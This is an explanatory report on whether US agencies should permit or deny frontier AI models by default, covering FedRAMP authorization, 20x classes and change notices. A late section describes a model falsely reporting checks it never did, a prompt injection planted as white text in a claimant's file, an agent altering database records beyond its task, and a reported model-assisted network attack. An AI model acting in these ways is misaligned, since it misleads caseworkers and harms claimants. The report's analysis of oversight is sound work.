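# Default permit versus default deny rules for government adoption of frontier models

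## What a default rule decides, and who decides in the US government

A default permit rule allows people to use a tool until someone prohibits it, while a default deny rule prohibits its use until someone approves it. The terms come from computer security, where engineers have argued for half a century about which rule a careful designer should start from. Governments now face the same choice over general-purpose AI systems such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can summarize a statute, read a medical record or write computer code. Any civil servant with a web browser can use one without asking a superior. The most capable systems at a given time are called frontier models. Developers release new ones every few months, so a government department always has access to several that none of its officials has examined.

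Under default permit, staff may use a tool, or use it for a particular purpose, until someone with authority finds a reason to stop them. Under default deny, they may not do so until someone with authority approves it. Both rules involve review, and two agencies with opposite defaults could eventually approve and forbid the same tools. The rules differ in how they treat tools and uses that have not yet been approved or forbidden.

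A default rule determines whether staff can use a tool while it is under review. A slow review therefore keeps a bad tool in use under default permit and delays the use of a good one under default deny.

A default rule also determines who has to produce evidence. Under default permit, the person who objects must show a risk, while under default deny, the office that wants the tool or the company selling it must show that the risk is acceptable. This hardly matters for an old, well-studied product, because either side can get the evidence. But there may be little evidence about a model that came out last month, and then the side that has to produce it loses.

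The default rule also affects who can be blamed. Under default deny, an official has to approve a tool by name, so if it leaks data, investigators know who made the decision. No one has to sign off on a delay, and the staff who went a year without a useful tool and the members of the public who waited longer for an answer rarely learn that they had anything to complain about. This gives officials a reason to refuse or not respond that has little to do with how risky the tool is. Default permit shifts the risk of blame to the employee who used the tool and to anyone who could have stopped its use and didn't.

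A caseworker in a public benefits office might want to use a chatbot to (a) summarize the public regulations on eligibility, (b) summarize a claimant's file, including medical and income records, and (c) act as an agent, meaning an AI system that takes steps in other software on its own, to draft and file letters denying claims. If no official has ruled on the chatbot, pure default permit lets the caseworker start all three tasks immediately, and the denials will go out unless someone with authority steps in. Under pure default deny, all three tasks must wait for approval, even summarizing regulations that anyone may read online. Neither rule alone distinguishes summarizing public text from denying people's claims.

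### Fail-safe defaults

The standard argument for default deny comes from *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), which sets out eight principles for controlling access to stored data. One of them, "fail-safe defaults," is to "base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion," an idea the paper credits to a 1965 suggestion by E. Glaser. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that a conservative designer should need reasons to allow access to a file, not reasons to refuse it. In any large system, designers will fail to consider some files carefully, and it is safer to deny access to those files by default.

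Their best argument is that mistakes are easier to notice under default deny. A flaw in a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who should get in, and that person complains, so the flaw is found quickly. If a mechanism instead works by excluding people, a flaw tends to let in someone it should have stopped, which may go unnoticed in normal use. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the everyday example of a store's emergency exit, which lets people out in an emergency but lets nobody in from outside.

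The argument about mistakes works only when a wrong refusal is visible. Inside a computer system it usually is, because locked-out users have no other way in and complain. If a caseworker whose agency wrongly refuses a chatbot opens a personal account on a phone instead, nobody complains, and the agency's error stays as hidden as a wrong permission would have been. Under Saltzer and Schroeder's related principle of "psychological acceptability," designers should make protection easy enough that users routinely apply it correctly. They offered all eight of their principles as warnings, not absolute rules.

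Massacci raises a different objection in *Is 'deny access' a valid 'fail-safe default' principle*. He says security designers have always read the 1975 principle as if denying access were always safe, and he doubts that this is enough for connected cars and aircraft. A control system that locks out the pilot has denied access but has not failed safely. The same reasoning applies to government offices, because whether a refusal is safe depends on the harm it does. Refusing an agent that files denials spares claimants some wrongful letters, but refusing a tool that would have caught those letters lets more of them go out.

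### The two federal software controls

Federal security rules contain both defaults. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards body, keeps a catalog of security measures, called controls, under the number SP 800-53. Two of them concern which programs may run on a system. FedRAMP, the government-wide program for approving cloud services, gives their wording on its page *Configuration Management (CM)*, which reproduces the catalog as NIST last modified it in May 2026. Control CM-7(4) is an "allow-all, deny-by-exception policy", under which the agency lists forbidden programs and everything else runs. Control CM-7(5) is a "deny-all, permit-by-exception policy", under which the agency lists authorized programs and nothing else runs. The official titles are easy to misread because each names the exception, so "Deny-by-exception" is default permit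 and "Allow-by-exception" is default deny.

The controls an agency must adopt depend on the sensitivity of the system. Officials separately rate the harm that would follow from a loss of confidentiality, of integrity (someone alters the data) and of availability (the system goes down) as low, moderate or high, and the system takes the highest of the three ratings. NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* lists the mandatory starting set of controls, or baseline, for each level. The moderate and high baselines include the default-deny control for software, but the low baseline does not. No baseline includes the default-permit control. FedRAMP, which sorts cloud services into lettered classes, includes the default-deny control in Classes C and D but not in the less demanding Class B, and it does not include the default-permit control in any class.

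No baseline requires default permit, and default deny becomes the starting point once a system holds information whose loss would do more than minor harm. An agency must still configure a low-impact system for essential functions only and restrict any software it has named as off limits, which in practice comes close to default permit with a blocklist. NIST lets agencies add controls to any baseline or drop them, as long as they record a defensible reason.

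Both controls govern programs that run on the agency's own system, but a chatbot usually runs somewhere else. A caseworker who opens one in a browser is running only the browser, which is certainly on the authorized list. In its discussion of the control, reproduced on the compliance reference site STIGViewer, NIST mentions that agencies may also apply authorized lists to user actions and websites. An agency that has not done so can enforce strict default deny for software on its laptops while leaving open every AI website that nobody has blocked.

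### What a default can attach to

A laptop of that kind is under both defaults, one for programs and the other for websites. This is common in large agencies because a default can apply to any of at least six things.

The broadest unit a rule can cover is the vendor. NIST's discussion, excerpted in myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*, allows an agency to limit its authorized list to software from a specific source. An agency may also permit vendors by default and bar one company by name.

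A default rule can also apply to a product, which is a narrower unit than a vendor. The unit in FedRAMP is the "cloud service offering", which *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program* (Young, 2024) defines as a standalone product or a collection of services that a company offers together. (Shalanda Young was then director of the White House budget office.) An approval for a company's government chatbot therefore does not cover the same company's consumer chatbot, even if both use the same model.

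A developer can also replace the model inside a product without changing the product's name, so a default may apply to the model version. In June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on military AI. Chen (2026), in *Trump's latest memo puts 'most advanced AI in the world'*, reported that it requires companies to get approval before altering models that the military uses. This is a default deny rule for changes, under which the military keeps using the current model until a new one is approved. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to be skeptical of any system that saves effort by remembering the result of an earlier permission check, since that result can go out of date. An approval that carries over from one model to the next without a new check can go out of date in the same way.

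Other rules depend on the data involved. Under Young's memorandum, a cloud service needs FedRAMP approval if it creates, collects, processes, stores or maintains federal information on an agency's behalf. It exempts search engines, as well as widely available services that supply commercial information to agencies without collecting federal information. A rule based on data can treat two uses of the same chatbot differently, such as a question about public regulations and a question about a claimant's file.

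A default may also apply to a particular use of AI. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, told agencies that AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants, or quality control before a job offer, likely falls outside the category of uses that call for extra risk management, which the White House budget office calls high-impact AI, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). Agencies could therefore treat the same model, in the same product from the same vendor, differently depending on the task.

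The smallest unit a default rule can cover is a single action, and this unit matters most for agents. An agency could let an agent read case files and draft letters but require a person to approve each letter before the agent sends it. The 1975 principle of least privilege, which holds that every program should run with the fewest privileges its job requires, supports this kind of limit.

A single benefits office might let staff open any website that nobody has blocked, run only listed programs, keep claimants' data out of everything except approved products, and hold each letter an AI agent writes until a supervisor has reviewed it. Its security chief could truthfully describe the office as default permit or as default deny. Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for a rule that is neither. A prescript is a step that a person must complete before access, which prompts human judgment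 and so discourages abuse. An agency would be using one if it made caseworkers write down why a claimant's file had to go into the chatbot, then let them proceed without anyone else's approval.

### Who decides

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA) makes each agency head responsible for the security of that agency's systems. This is the main reason the federal government has no single answer on whether staff may use a given model. Young stated explicitly that a government-wide cloud approval does not displace agency heads' authority under FISMA to determine their own security needs. FISMA is also part of the legal basis for the mandatory NIST baselines.

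An authorizing official, rather than the agency head, reviews individual systems. Young defines this person as a senior official or executive with the authority to formally assume responsibility for operating a system at an acceptable level of risk. The official's signed decision, called an authorization to operate (ATO), is the main form of default deny in federal computing, since a system should not run without that signature. Most of the evidence comes from the seller. FedRAMP's playbook for agencies (2021) makes the cloud provider responsible for delivering the security package, which an agency team reviews so that the authorizing official can make a risk-based decision.

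The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the Executive Office of the President, writes memoranda that bind federal agencies, so one memorandum can set a default for nearly the whole executive branch. OMB created FedRAMP by memorandum in 2011. When Congress wrote the program into law in 2022, it left OMB to define which cloud services the program covers. OMB can also limit agencies' discretion, for instance by forbidding them to adjust particular security controls.

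The General Services Administration (GSA) runs FedRAMP and does much of the government's buying. It does not decide whether the benefits office gets its chatbot, and Young noted that a FedRAMP approval is not an endorsement of a product. GSA's influence comes from what it certifies and the terms on which it buys. Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*, reported that GSA issued AI-specific contract language in October 2026, effective October 19, with some changes that industry groups had requested during public comment.

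The last body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department division that tests AI models. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in keeping with an executive order of September 29, 2026 that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order left existing legal definitions unchanged, according to Dickey's *AI by any other name?*. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found that some agencies were still writing "AI" in December.

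CAISI tests models that companies submit voluntarily and supplies evidence, which someone needs under either default. It does not approve or bar models. The White House finalized a framework for that testing in August 2026 but had still not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's funding, has no permanent director, and has stopped publishing its research. Some evidence still comes out through partners. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a test meant to help agencies judge the risks of models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes it as the first from the company's partnership with CAISI.

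The center is also moving closer to the president's staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan for three of the center's senior officials to report to the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might soften findings to suit the industry, while others expected the center to gain prominence and perhaps money. The outcome matters to authorizing officials who want an independent view of a new model.

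## How cloud services are authorized: FISMA and FedRAMP

An official deciding whether a benefits office may use a chatbot gets most of the evidence from FedRAMP, not from the center that tests AI models. This evidence covers security, meaning how the company protects the data that staff send it, who can log in, and what the company does after a break-in. It is almost no help in judging whether the chatbot summarizes a claimant's file correctly. Officials still need it because FISMA holds the agency responsible for its information even when it is stored on a company's servers, which a benefits office has no practical way to inspect.

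Federal cloud security starts as default deny, because an agency must authorize a service before using it in a federal system. After that, it is much closer to default permit, because other agencies must presume that the security assessment is adequate and the provider can usually change the service without prior approval.

### From the company's evidence to the agency's signature

A company begins the older route, which FedRAMP calls Rev5 after the fifth revision of NIST's control catalog, by filing documents that explain how it meets each control in the baseline. On the newer route, FedRAMP 20x, it begins by supplying measured results wherever it can. FedRAMP (2026) requires every 20x applicant to submit an overview of the service, an account of how it meets each requirement, and a real or sample copy of the monitoring report that agencies will later receive. The applicant must have checked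 the package within the previous seven days and is responsible for its accuracy even if a consultant wrote it.

An outside firm usually tests the company's claims, and the company hires and pays that firm. ProPublica reported in March 2026 that FedRAMP had tried to offset this conflict of interest by encouraging assessors to share their concerns confidentially. Two firms that Microsoft hired in 2020 did so. A former FedRAMP reviewer told ProPublica that both firms admitted they could barely get the information they needed for a proper assessment. One of them, Kratos, says it stands by its official assessment.

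FedRAMP then decides whether to certify the service, through one of two paths. On the agency path, an agency assesses the service, its authorizing official signs, and FedRAMP reviews the package so that other agencies can reuse it. On the program path, the FedRAMP director signs, and the company needs no agency sponsor.

An agency must still issue its own ATO before it uses a certified cloud service. FedRAMP warns agencies never to issue an ATO for the cloud service itself. Instead, an agency official authorizes the agency system that uses the service, and so accepts the risk of that particular use, with its own data, settings and connections to other software.

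In FedRAMP's *Initial Agency Authorization*, the agency starts with its own needs and reviews the company's package later. The benefits office would first write down that caseworkers want to summarize claimants' files, that medical and income records will pass through the chatbot, and that nobody may use it to send denial letters. It would rate the sensitivity of its own system and choose controls to match. It would then compare certified products and check which features each certification covers. After configuring the product and testing that logins and activity logs work, the office would explain the remaining risks to the authorizing official. The signed ATO should name the approved use, the information involved and any restrictions.

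FedRAMP also lets agencies run short pilots of a service if their own policies permit. A pilot may use only public information or information whose loss would do negligible harm, and the agency must set the users, data, duration and prohibited uses beforehand. A caseworker might get a chatbot fairly soon this way to summarize published regulations, though FedRAMP states that a pilot does not waive the authorization requirement.

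### The presumption of adequacy

Before FedRAMP, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes read the same federal requirements differently. The White House created the program so that all agencies could use one assessment. Under a law Congress passed in 2022, once a service holds a FedRAMP certification at a given impact level, an agency must presume that the assessment is adequate for its own authorization to operate (ATO) at that level or below. The presumption lasts as long as the company meets its monitoring duties.

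The presumption requires an official who wants more evidence to give a reason. Otherwise, the company would have to satisfy each agency's official in turn. The final agency rules, which FedRAMP (2026) launched on June 24 and put into force on July 4, bar agencies from demanding material beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP. Agencies may still ask clarifying questions, but they must meet the same test before insisting that a company use the older route instead of 20x, or the agency path instead of the program path.

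There are two grounds on which an agency may overcome the presumption, and Young set out both in the July 2024 memorandum, which OMB numbered M-24-15:

1. The agency has a "demonstrable need" for security requirements beyond those in the package. Young's example is an agency that must add controls to satisfy a law that applies to its particular use.
2. The information in the package is "wholly or substantially deficient for the purposes of performing an authorization."

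An agency that does extra work and issues a new authorization must record why it found the earlier package deficient, and must tell FedRAMP. The FedRAMP director decides whether the agency's additional needs justify spending FedRAMP resources on a revised package.

Agency heads keep their powers under FISMA, so officials can still refuse to sign, for example because a certified service doesn't suit the agency's work or its remaining risks are too high for the records involved. But the presumption weakens the incentive to delay that default deny creates, because an official who approves a certified service can cite the law, while one who asks for another test has to send FedRAMP a written justification.

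The shift toward default permit goes further once a service is running. Young told FedRAMP to monitor a company's process for making changes instead of the individual changes, and to let companies deploy them "without requiring advance approval from FedRAMP or an authorizing official". That covers ordinary security fixes, but it can also cover new models added to a certified product. An agency that notices a change and objects to it can withdraw its ATO.

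FedRAMP has relaxed its monitoring requirements for agencies. In the preview that FedRAMP (2026) published in May, agencies "MUST" review each ongoing report from the company and "MUST" agree on a monitoring plan with it. Under the final rules, agencies "SHOULD" review each report, and the plan is omitted. Young's memorandum still requires agencies to review monitoring material regularly, so the duty remains but is less specific.

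Agencies did not do this reliably under the stricter language either. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, examined two cloud systems each at the State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs departments and the Small Business Administration. According to GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), the agencies fully carried out continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems and did not always review what the companies sent them. GAO chose the agencies partly for how many cloud authorizations they had, so the result may not hold across the government. Still, it suggests that a service can run for a long time without anyone reading its reports.

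A service can keep its certification when no agency is using it. FedRAMP lets the service stay in its public marketplace while the company looks for a new agency customer. The listing carries a notice that neither FedRAMP nor any agency is overseeing the service's monitoring.

### What M-24-15 places outside FedRAMP

FedRAMP applies only to unclassified systems that are not national security systems. Young's exemptions for search engines and commercial information services belong to a list of six, which FedRAMP repeated in its 2026 rules:

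- systems that serve a single agency's operations, run on cloud infrastructure, and are not a shared service
- social media and communications platforms that staff use under the agency's social media policy
- search engines
- widely available services that provide commercially available information but do not collect federal information
- ancillary services whose compromise would pose a negligible risk, such as tools that only take in data from public sources
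- anything else that the FedRAMP Board excludes with the agreement of the Federal Chief Information Officer

The FedRAMP director can make exceptions with OMB's approval. A service the list doesn't cover needs no FedRAMP certification, but the agency must still meet its other duties under security, privacy and records law.

Chatbots don't fit neatly into these categories. Staff often use them like search engines, but the company may store what they type. The fourth category might cover a caseworker's question about published eligibility rules, but not a claimant's file pasted into the same chatbot. The first category could cover an agency that builds its own tool by running a downloadable model for its staff on rented servers, though the rented infrastructure would still need certification.

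### How well the entry rule has held

OMB required agencies to use FedRAMP, but some also used cloud services that the program had not authorized. GAO's *Cloud Security* (2024) found that nine agencies reported doing so, even though the 24 largest agencies had increased their FedRAMP authorizations by about 60 percent between July 2019 and April 2023. OMB had still not acted on GAO's earlier recommendation to monitor compliance adequately.

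GAO also tried to find out what authorization cost but mostly couldn't. Estimates from agencies and companies ranged from tens of thousands of dollars to millions, partly because they counted costs differently and OMB had not told them what to track. Companies said it was hard to find an agency sponsor, and agencies said they lacked the money and staff to sponsor anyone. GAO has since closed all three of its recommendations as implemented, two of them because Young's memorandum told agencies to report costs and changed the process. The closures show that OMB issued the guidance, not that costs fell or that agencies stopped using unauthorized services.

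A second GAO report, from 2026, describes similar problems for the agencies buying services. Officials at 15 agencies told GAO they had difficulty finding authorized vendors, and 11 of those agencies had significantly delayed or failed to make a purchase because the vendor could not or would not go through FedRAMP. The Department of Housing and Urban Development had to restart a purchase when a certified vendor gave up its authorization midway because it cost too much to maintain. Two vendors that the Transportation Department was sponsoring withdrew partway through the process. Services in the program make up less than one percent of those on the commercial market.

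GAO reports that some agencies responded by sponsoring vendors or looking for partner agencies, and some accepted the risk of using an unauthorized provider. So, as the earlier argument about wrong refusals would predict, a default deny rule that made approval hard to get kept some useful tools out of agencies and also led agencies to use unapproved ones.

The rule failed in a third way with Microsoft's GCC High, a suite of cloud services for sensitive government data. ProPublica reported that the Justice Department approved GCC High for its own use in early 2020, and that FedRAMP began its review that April. Reviewers asked for diagrams showing where the system encrypts data moving between servers, and said they never got adequate ones. Other agencies could deploy GCC High during the review, so it spread across the government for nearly five years. In late 2024 reviewers still reported a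 "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture." FedRAMP authorized it anyway, with a warning to buyers, largely because so many agencies already depended on it.

Microsoft told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, and its main contact with the government blamed FedRAMP for never setting a standard for the diagrams. Whoever was at fault, one agency's approval had in effect changed the rule for every other agency from default deny to default permit. By the time FedRAMP was ready to decide, a refusal would have forced departments to remove a system they relied on.

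FedRAMP does not enforce the entry rule. On its *Federal Agencies* page, it describes itself as neither an oversight nor an enforcement body and leaves that work to OMB, GAO and the agencies' own inspectors general. In March 2026, the inspectors general published a review that drew on 35 reports issued between 2014 and 2024 and identified recurring weaknesses in cloud security, according to the trade publication MeriTalk.

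### FedRAMP 20x

FedRAMP (2025) reported that, at the start of fiscal year 2025, final authorization was taking more than a year and sometimes nearly two, and just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years. In March 2025, GSA announced FedRAMP 20x to replace this process. One goal is to validate at least 80 percent of the requirements with automated checks.

FedRAMP 20x relies mainly on key security indicators, which are short statements of security outcomes that a company has to demonstrate. For example, one indicator in FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) requires a company to show that it "persistently" reviews whether its training is effective, both for all employees and specifically for those in high-risk roles, developers and incident responders. On the older route, a company might satisfy several separate training controls by describing its courses in a security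 plan. The indicator maps onto at least ten NIST controls, so the underlying catalog is the same, but the evidence is now a continuing measurement instead of a written description.

FedRAMP also replaced the low, moderate and high labels with four classes. FedRAMP says a class describes how much information a certification package contains, not how secure the product is. The agency still rates its own system and makes its own authorization decision. The counts in the last column come from Will (2026), *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification*.

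| Class | Closest old label | Intended for | 20x products, early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | FedRAMP Ready | Companies new to government work | 7 certified |
| B | Low | First production uses | 12 pilot certifications, no full ones |
| C | Moderate | Mature companies, deeper assessment | 1 full certification (Perplexity), about 14 pilot ones, including ChatGPT |
| D | High | High-stakes systems | None |

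Nearly 100 more products had begun the process, including some from Anthropic. Google's Gemini for Government is among the Class B pilots.

Class A has the loosest entry requirements. A company must have passed an audit within the past 12 months, typically a SOC 2 Type II, a private-sector audit of whether its security controls worked over a period of time. It must also address a short list of FedRAMP rules and seven key security indicators. An independent check of the package before submission is optional. In exchange, FedRAMP says agencies should not authorize a Class A service for more than 12 months unless the company is seeking a higher class. This time limit moves the process toward default deny, because authorization ends unless someone acts to extend it. But the limit is only a recommendation ("SHOULD NOT"), and a company can avoid it by starting on the next class.

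Most companies using the 20x route also no longer need an agency sponsor. Young's memorandum had provided for certification without one, and companies seeking 20x Class A, B or C now apply directly to FedRAMP. Class D still requires a sponsor. For the older route, FedRAMP (2026) created only two temporary openings, on August 10, for companies that had lost a sponsor or held the retired "Ready" status. Dropping sponsors removes one of the obstacles GAO recorded in 2024. It also means that a service can be certified before any agency has examined it for a real use, and that FedRAMP's staff do the whole review.

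### The AI priority track and the two months

In August 2025 FedRAMP began moving some chatbots to the front of the line. The track was for conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely, and FedRAMP (2025) set five criteria. The service had to:

1. offer business-grade account features, such as single sign-on, role-based access and usage analytics
2. keep customer data separate and protected, so that nothing a model learned from it could leave the customer's environment without permission
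3. show demand from at least five of the large agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of agency chief information officers
4. be available through GSA's main catalog of pre-negotiated contracts
5. be able to meet the requirements for a 20x authorization within two months of acceptance

None of the five is about how well a model performs or how it behaves. ChatGPT Enterprise was the first to join the list, on September 2, 2025, with a plan to complete the Low authorization by early November.

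OpenAI did not announce a certification until April 27, 2026, almost eight months after its acceptance. Comparing that wait with the two months in the criteria is a little unfair to both OpenAI and FedRAMP. OpenAI (2026) announced the Moderate level, which is more demanding than the Low level it had planned, and the certification covered the company's programming interface as well as ChatGPT Enterprise. The government also shut down for six weeks in autumn 2025, and FedRAMP could not meet with companies during that time. Even excluding the shutdown, the wait was more than three times as long as the criteria's two months. OpenAI noted that, even with the certification, each agency would still make its own authorization decision.

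The short deadline was plausible for simpler cases. According to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*, submissions for the first pilot opened on May 30, 2025, and the first authorizations came in late July. The main dates, including those in FedRAMP's public change log and *Timeline*, are as follows.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 25, 2024 | OMB issues M-24-15 | Young |
| March 21, 2025 | GSA announces the new direction that becomes 20x | FedRAMP |
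| Late July 2025 | First 20x Low pilot authorizations | FedRAMP |
| August 18, 2025 | AI priority criteria take effect | FedRAMP |
| September 2, 2025 | ChatGPT joins the priority list | FedRAMP |
| October 1 to November 12, 2025 | Government shutdown | FedRAMP |
| March 2026 | Moderate pilot ends with 8 authorizations from 14 submissions | FedRAMP |
| April 27, 2026 | OpenAI announces its Moderate authorization | OpenAI |
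| May 4, 2026 | "Authorization" becomes "certification", and classes replace impact levels | FedRAMP |
| June 24, 2026 | Final Consolidated Rules for 2026 | FedRAMP |
| August 3 and 31, 2026 | Applications open for Class A, then for B and C | FedRAMP |
| November 3, 2026 | FedScoop reports the first full Class C, for Perplexity | Will |

Perplexity received its certification 27 months after the memorandum. The certification lets GSA and the Department of Agriculture use the company's AI search products. No AI product has yet been certified through 20x for the most sensitive unclassified systems, because the Class D pilot is due in late 2026 and formal certification in early 2027.

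### Does speed lower the standard?

Former FedRAMP workers told ProPublica that it has become little more than a rubber stamp for industry. The Trump administration's cost-cutting effort, the Department of Government Efficiency, had reduced the program to about two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. Meanwhile, FedRAMP completed 144 authorizations in fiscal year 2025, more than five times the yearly average of its first 13 years. In the first FedRAMP 20x pilot, it finished 13 reviews and granted 12 authorizations.

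These figures are less damning than they look. Only about a dozen of the 144 came through 20x, so most of the jump came from clearing a backlog of packages on the older route. A high pass rate could mean that reviewers were lenient or that well-prepared companies volunteered first. The second pilot, at the Moderate level, initially authorized 8 of 14.

Some of the rule changes do loosen requirements. Class A makes the independent check before submission optional, and agencies have a weaker duty to read monitoring reports. Companies also have to report fewer incidents, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). They previously had to report incidents with a "potential" effect on federal data, and now they report those that affect it or are "likely" to. The company that had the break-in decides, at least at first, whether an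 effect is likely. FedRAMP added a separate process for outages, which companies publish on their own status pages.

FedRAMP replies that the old standard was weaker than it appeared. It describes a Rev5 certification as a review of filed paperwork at one point in time, while a 20x company must keep proving that its package matches the current state of its service. It also denies rushing. In a blog post that Will quotes, FedRAMP conceded that the pace had "at times felt overwhelmingly fast" to people in government, but pointed out that more than 17 months passed between announcing 20x and granting the first Class A certification. GSA told ProPublica that FedRAMP's job is to judge whether companies have supplied enough information for agencies to use, and that it now works under stronger oversight. GSA did not answer ProPublica's written questions about GCC High.

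The argument about evidence is sound but limited. Paperwork becomes outdated, while continuous measurement detects a security setting that someone switched off last week. But it detects problems only in what the company measures, and Class A requires seven indicators. The worry about lower standards therefore seems strongest for Class A and for the monitoring that follows certification. Class C has only one full certification, which is too few to judge by. A proper test would compare the flaws found after certification on each route, but the first 20x products have been in use for less than a year and a half.

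GCC High also counts against the simple version of the complaint, since FedRAMP lowered its standard there after an extremely slow review. It did so because agencies had come to depend on the product before the review was finished. The 20x pilots carry some of the same risk. FedRAMP says that agencies across the government already use pilot products widely, and the companies behind them have yet to earn full certification under the 2026 rules. It also says that it lacks the data to show this use in its marketplace, which in July 2026 stopped displaying how many agencies reuse each certification. Officials therefore can't look up which other agencies depend on a pilot product, although the company that sells it knows.

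## Checks on the model itself: tests, contract terms and updates

FedRAMP's assessors check the service around a chatbot's model, in much the same way as they would check a service that stored spreadsheets. They work from NIST controls, which are grouped into families such as access control, audit and accountability, incident response, and system and communications protection. For a benefits office's chatbot, that means checking who can log in, how the company encrypts claimants' files, how quickly it patches known flaws, and whether investigators could reconstruct a break-in from its logs.

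A language model can fail the office even when the right person has logged in, the encryption holds, and the company has patched its servers on time. It might misreport its own work, for example by telling a caseworker that it compared a claimant's bank statements with the application when it read only the application. It might follow instructions planted in a document, an attack known as prompt injection. For example, a claimant could hide a line of white text in a medical report instructing the model to describe the claimant as eligible. A model working as an agent might also exceed its task, for example by changing an address in the claims database when the caseworker asked only for a letter.

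Security controls still limit the harm. An agent with read-only access can't change an address, whatever instructions it picks up, and good logs let a supervisor see afterward what it did. But these controls don't measure how often the model fails, and that rate can change overnight when the company puts a new model on the same servers.

### When the company changes the model

FedRAMP uses NIST's definition of a "significant change", which is a change likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. The older rule, which appears in FedRAMP's *Significant Changes*, required agency authorizing officials to review and approve every significant change except routine maintenance. That was default deny for updates, because the old version stayed in place until an official approved the new one.

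In February 2026 FedRAMP offered companies an alternative to that rule, under which they would no longer have to "ask the government for permission to improve their own service" (*Delivering Significant Change*, 2026). FedRAMP's reason was that the permission rule had been one of the biggest incentives for companies to build separate government versions of their products. It wanted most companies on the older Rev5 route to switch by the end of the year.

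The new process relies on notices, and the company decides which kind a change needs. The table draws on FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026).

| Type of change | What the company owes agencies | FedRAMP's closest AI or software example |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | No notice | Normal code fixes and improvements in a regular development cycle |
| Adaptive | Notice within 10 business days after finishing | Adding a model to an approved AI service, if federal data does not reach a new service |
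| Transformative | Notice 30 and again 10 business days before starting, then more notices afterward | A new AI capability that affects federal data differently, such as training on it |
| Change of certification class | A new assessment | None |

FedRAMP therefore counts a new model as a significant change, but an adaptive one, which agencies can learn about after it has happened. It describes adaptive changes as typically invisible to customers and free of significant new security risks. That description fits a database upgrade but fits a new model poorly, since caseworkers may notice within a day that the summaries leave out different things.

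FedRAMP's AI examples classify a change as adaptive or transformative based on what happens to federal data. Switching to a far more capable model that runs on the same servers and sees the same files is adaptive, while connecting the old model to an outside company's service is transformative, even if the model's behavior stays the same. This makes sense for a security program, whose job is to protect data, but it means the size of a change in the model's behavior has almost no effect on how much warning an agency gets.

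Small updates may not trigger any notice. Developers often adjust a model without renaming it, and FedRAMP's guidance does not mention that case. A company could plausibly treat a lightly retrained model as one of the normal improvements in the top row.

A notice must include a short description of the change, the reason for it, its effect on customers, a plan for checking the affected security controls, and a copy of the business or security impact analysis. Companies may also include test results for the new model, a list of its known failures or a comparison with the old one, but FedRAMP does not require these. Companies must keep records of how they categorized each change, which FedRAMP can ask to see.

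FedRAMP can still require a company to get approval before changing its service, but only as part of a formal corrective action plan or similar agreement. Otherwise the agency bears the risk. In its *Significant Change Notifications*, FedRAMP expects officials who authorize a certified service to account for the risk that its provider will change it. An official who authorizes a chatbot therefore also accepts some risk from future models.

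OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is the clearest case so far of a new model reaching agencies without a new certification. A FedRAMP certification covers the listed service, here ChatGPT Enterprise and OpenAI's API, and not the models inside it. When OpenAI announced its certification in April 2026, it named GPT-5.5 among the models agencies could use. It previewed the GPT-5.6 family (Sol, Terra and Luna) on June 26 and released it broadly on July 9. Federal customers got it a day later, an OpenAI spokesperson said in Nextgov/FCW's August article *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*. By late July, all staff at the Department of Health and Human Services could use several of the models.

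Nextgov/FCW did not report how OpenAI categorized the change. Companies that already held a certification don't have to follow the new rules until 2027, so the deadlines below only illustrate how the rules work:

- If adding GPT-5.6 was an adaptive change that OpenAI finished on July 10, notice was due by July 24. Staff could have used the model for two weeks before their agency heard about it.
- If it was transformative, the first notice was due in late May, about a month before OpenAI's public preview.

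There is a good argument for this speed. Under the old rule, an agency that was slow to approve a change kept its staff on an older model, and older models also make things up and follow planted instructions. In its April pitch, OpenAI said agencies no longer had to choose between the newest AI and a trusted environment. The argument is weaker when a new model brings a new problem. GPT-5.6 Sol took part in an automated attack on the networks of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI would have to mention such an event in an adaptive change notice only if it judged the event to be a new risk resulting from the change.

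In June, Trump's memorandum took the opposite approach and required companies to get approval before altering models the military uses. Civilian agencies have no equivalent government-wide rule.

### Testing before release

The government delayed GPT-5.6 for everyone, not only for its own agencies. OpenAI had planned a general launch in June but began with a small group of partners at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) describes the July 9 release as the end of that staggered rollout. Agencies got the model one day after the public did.

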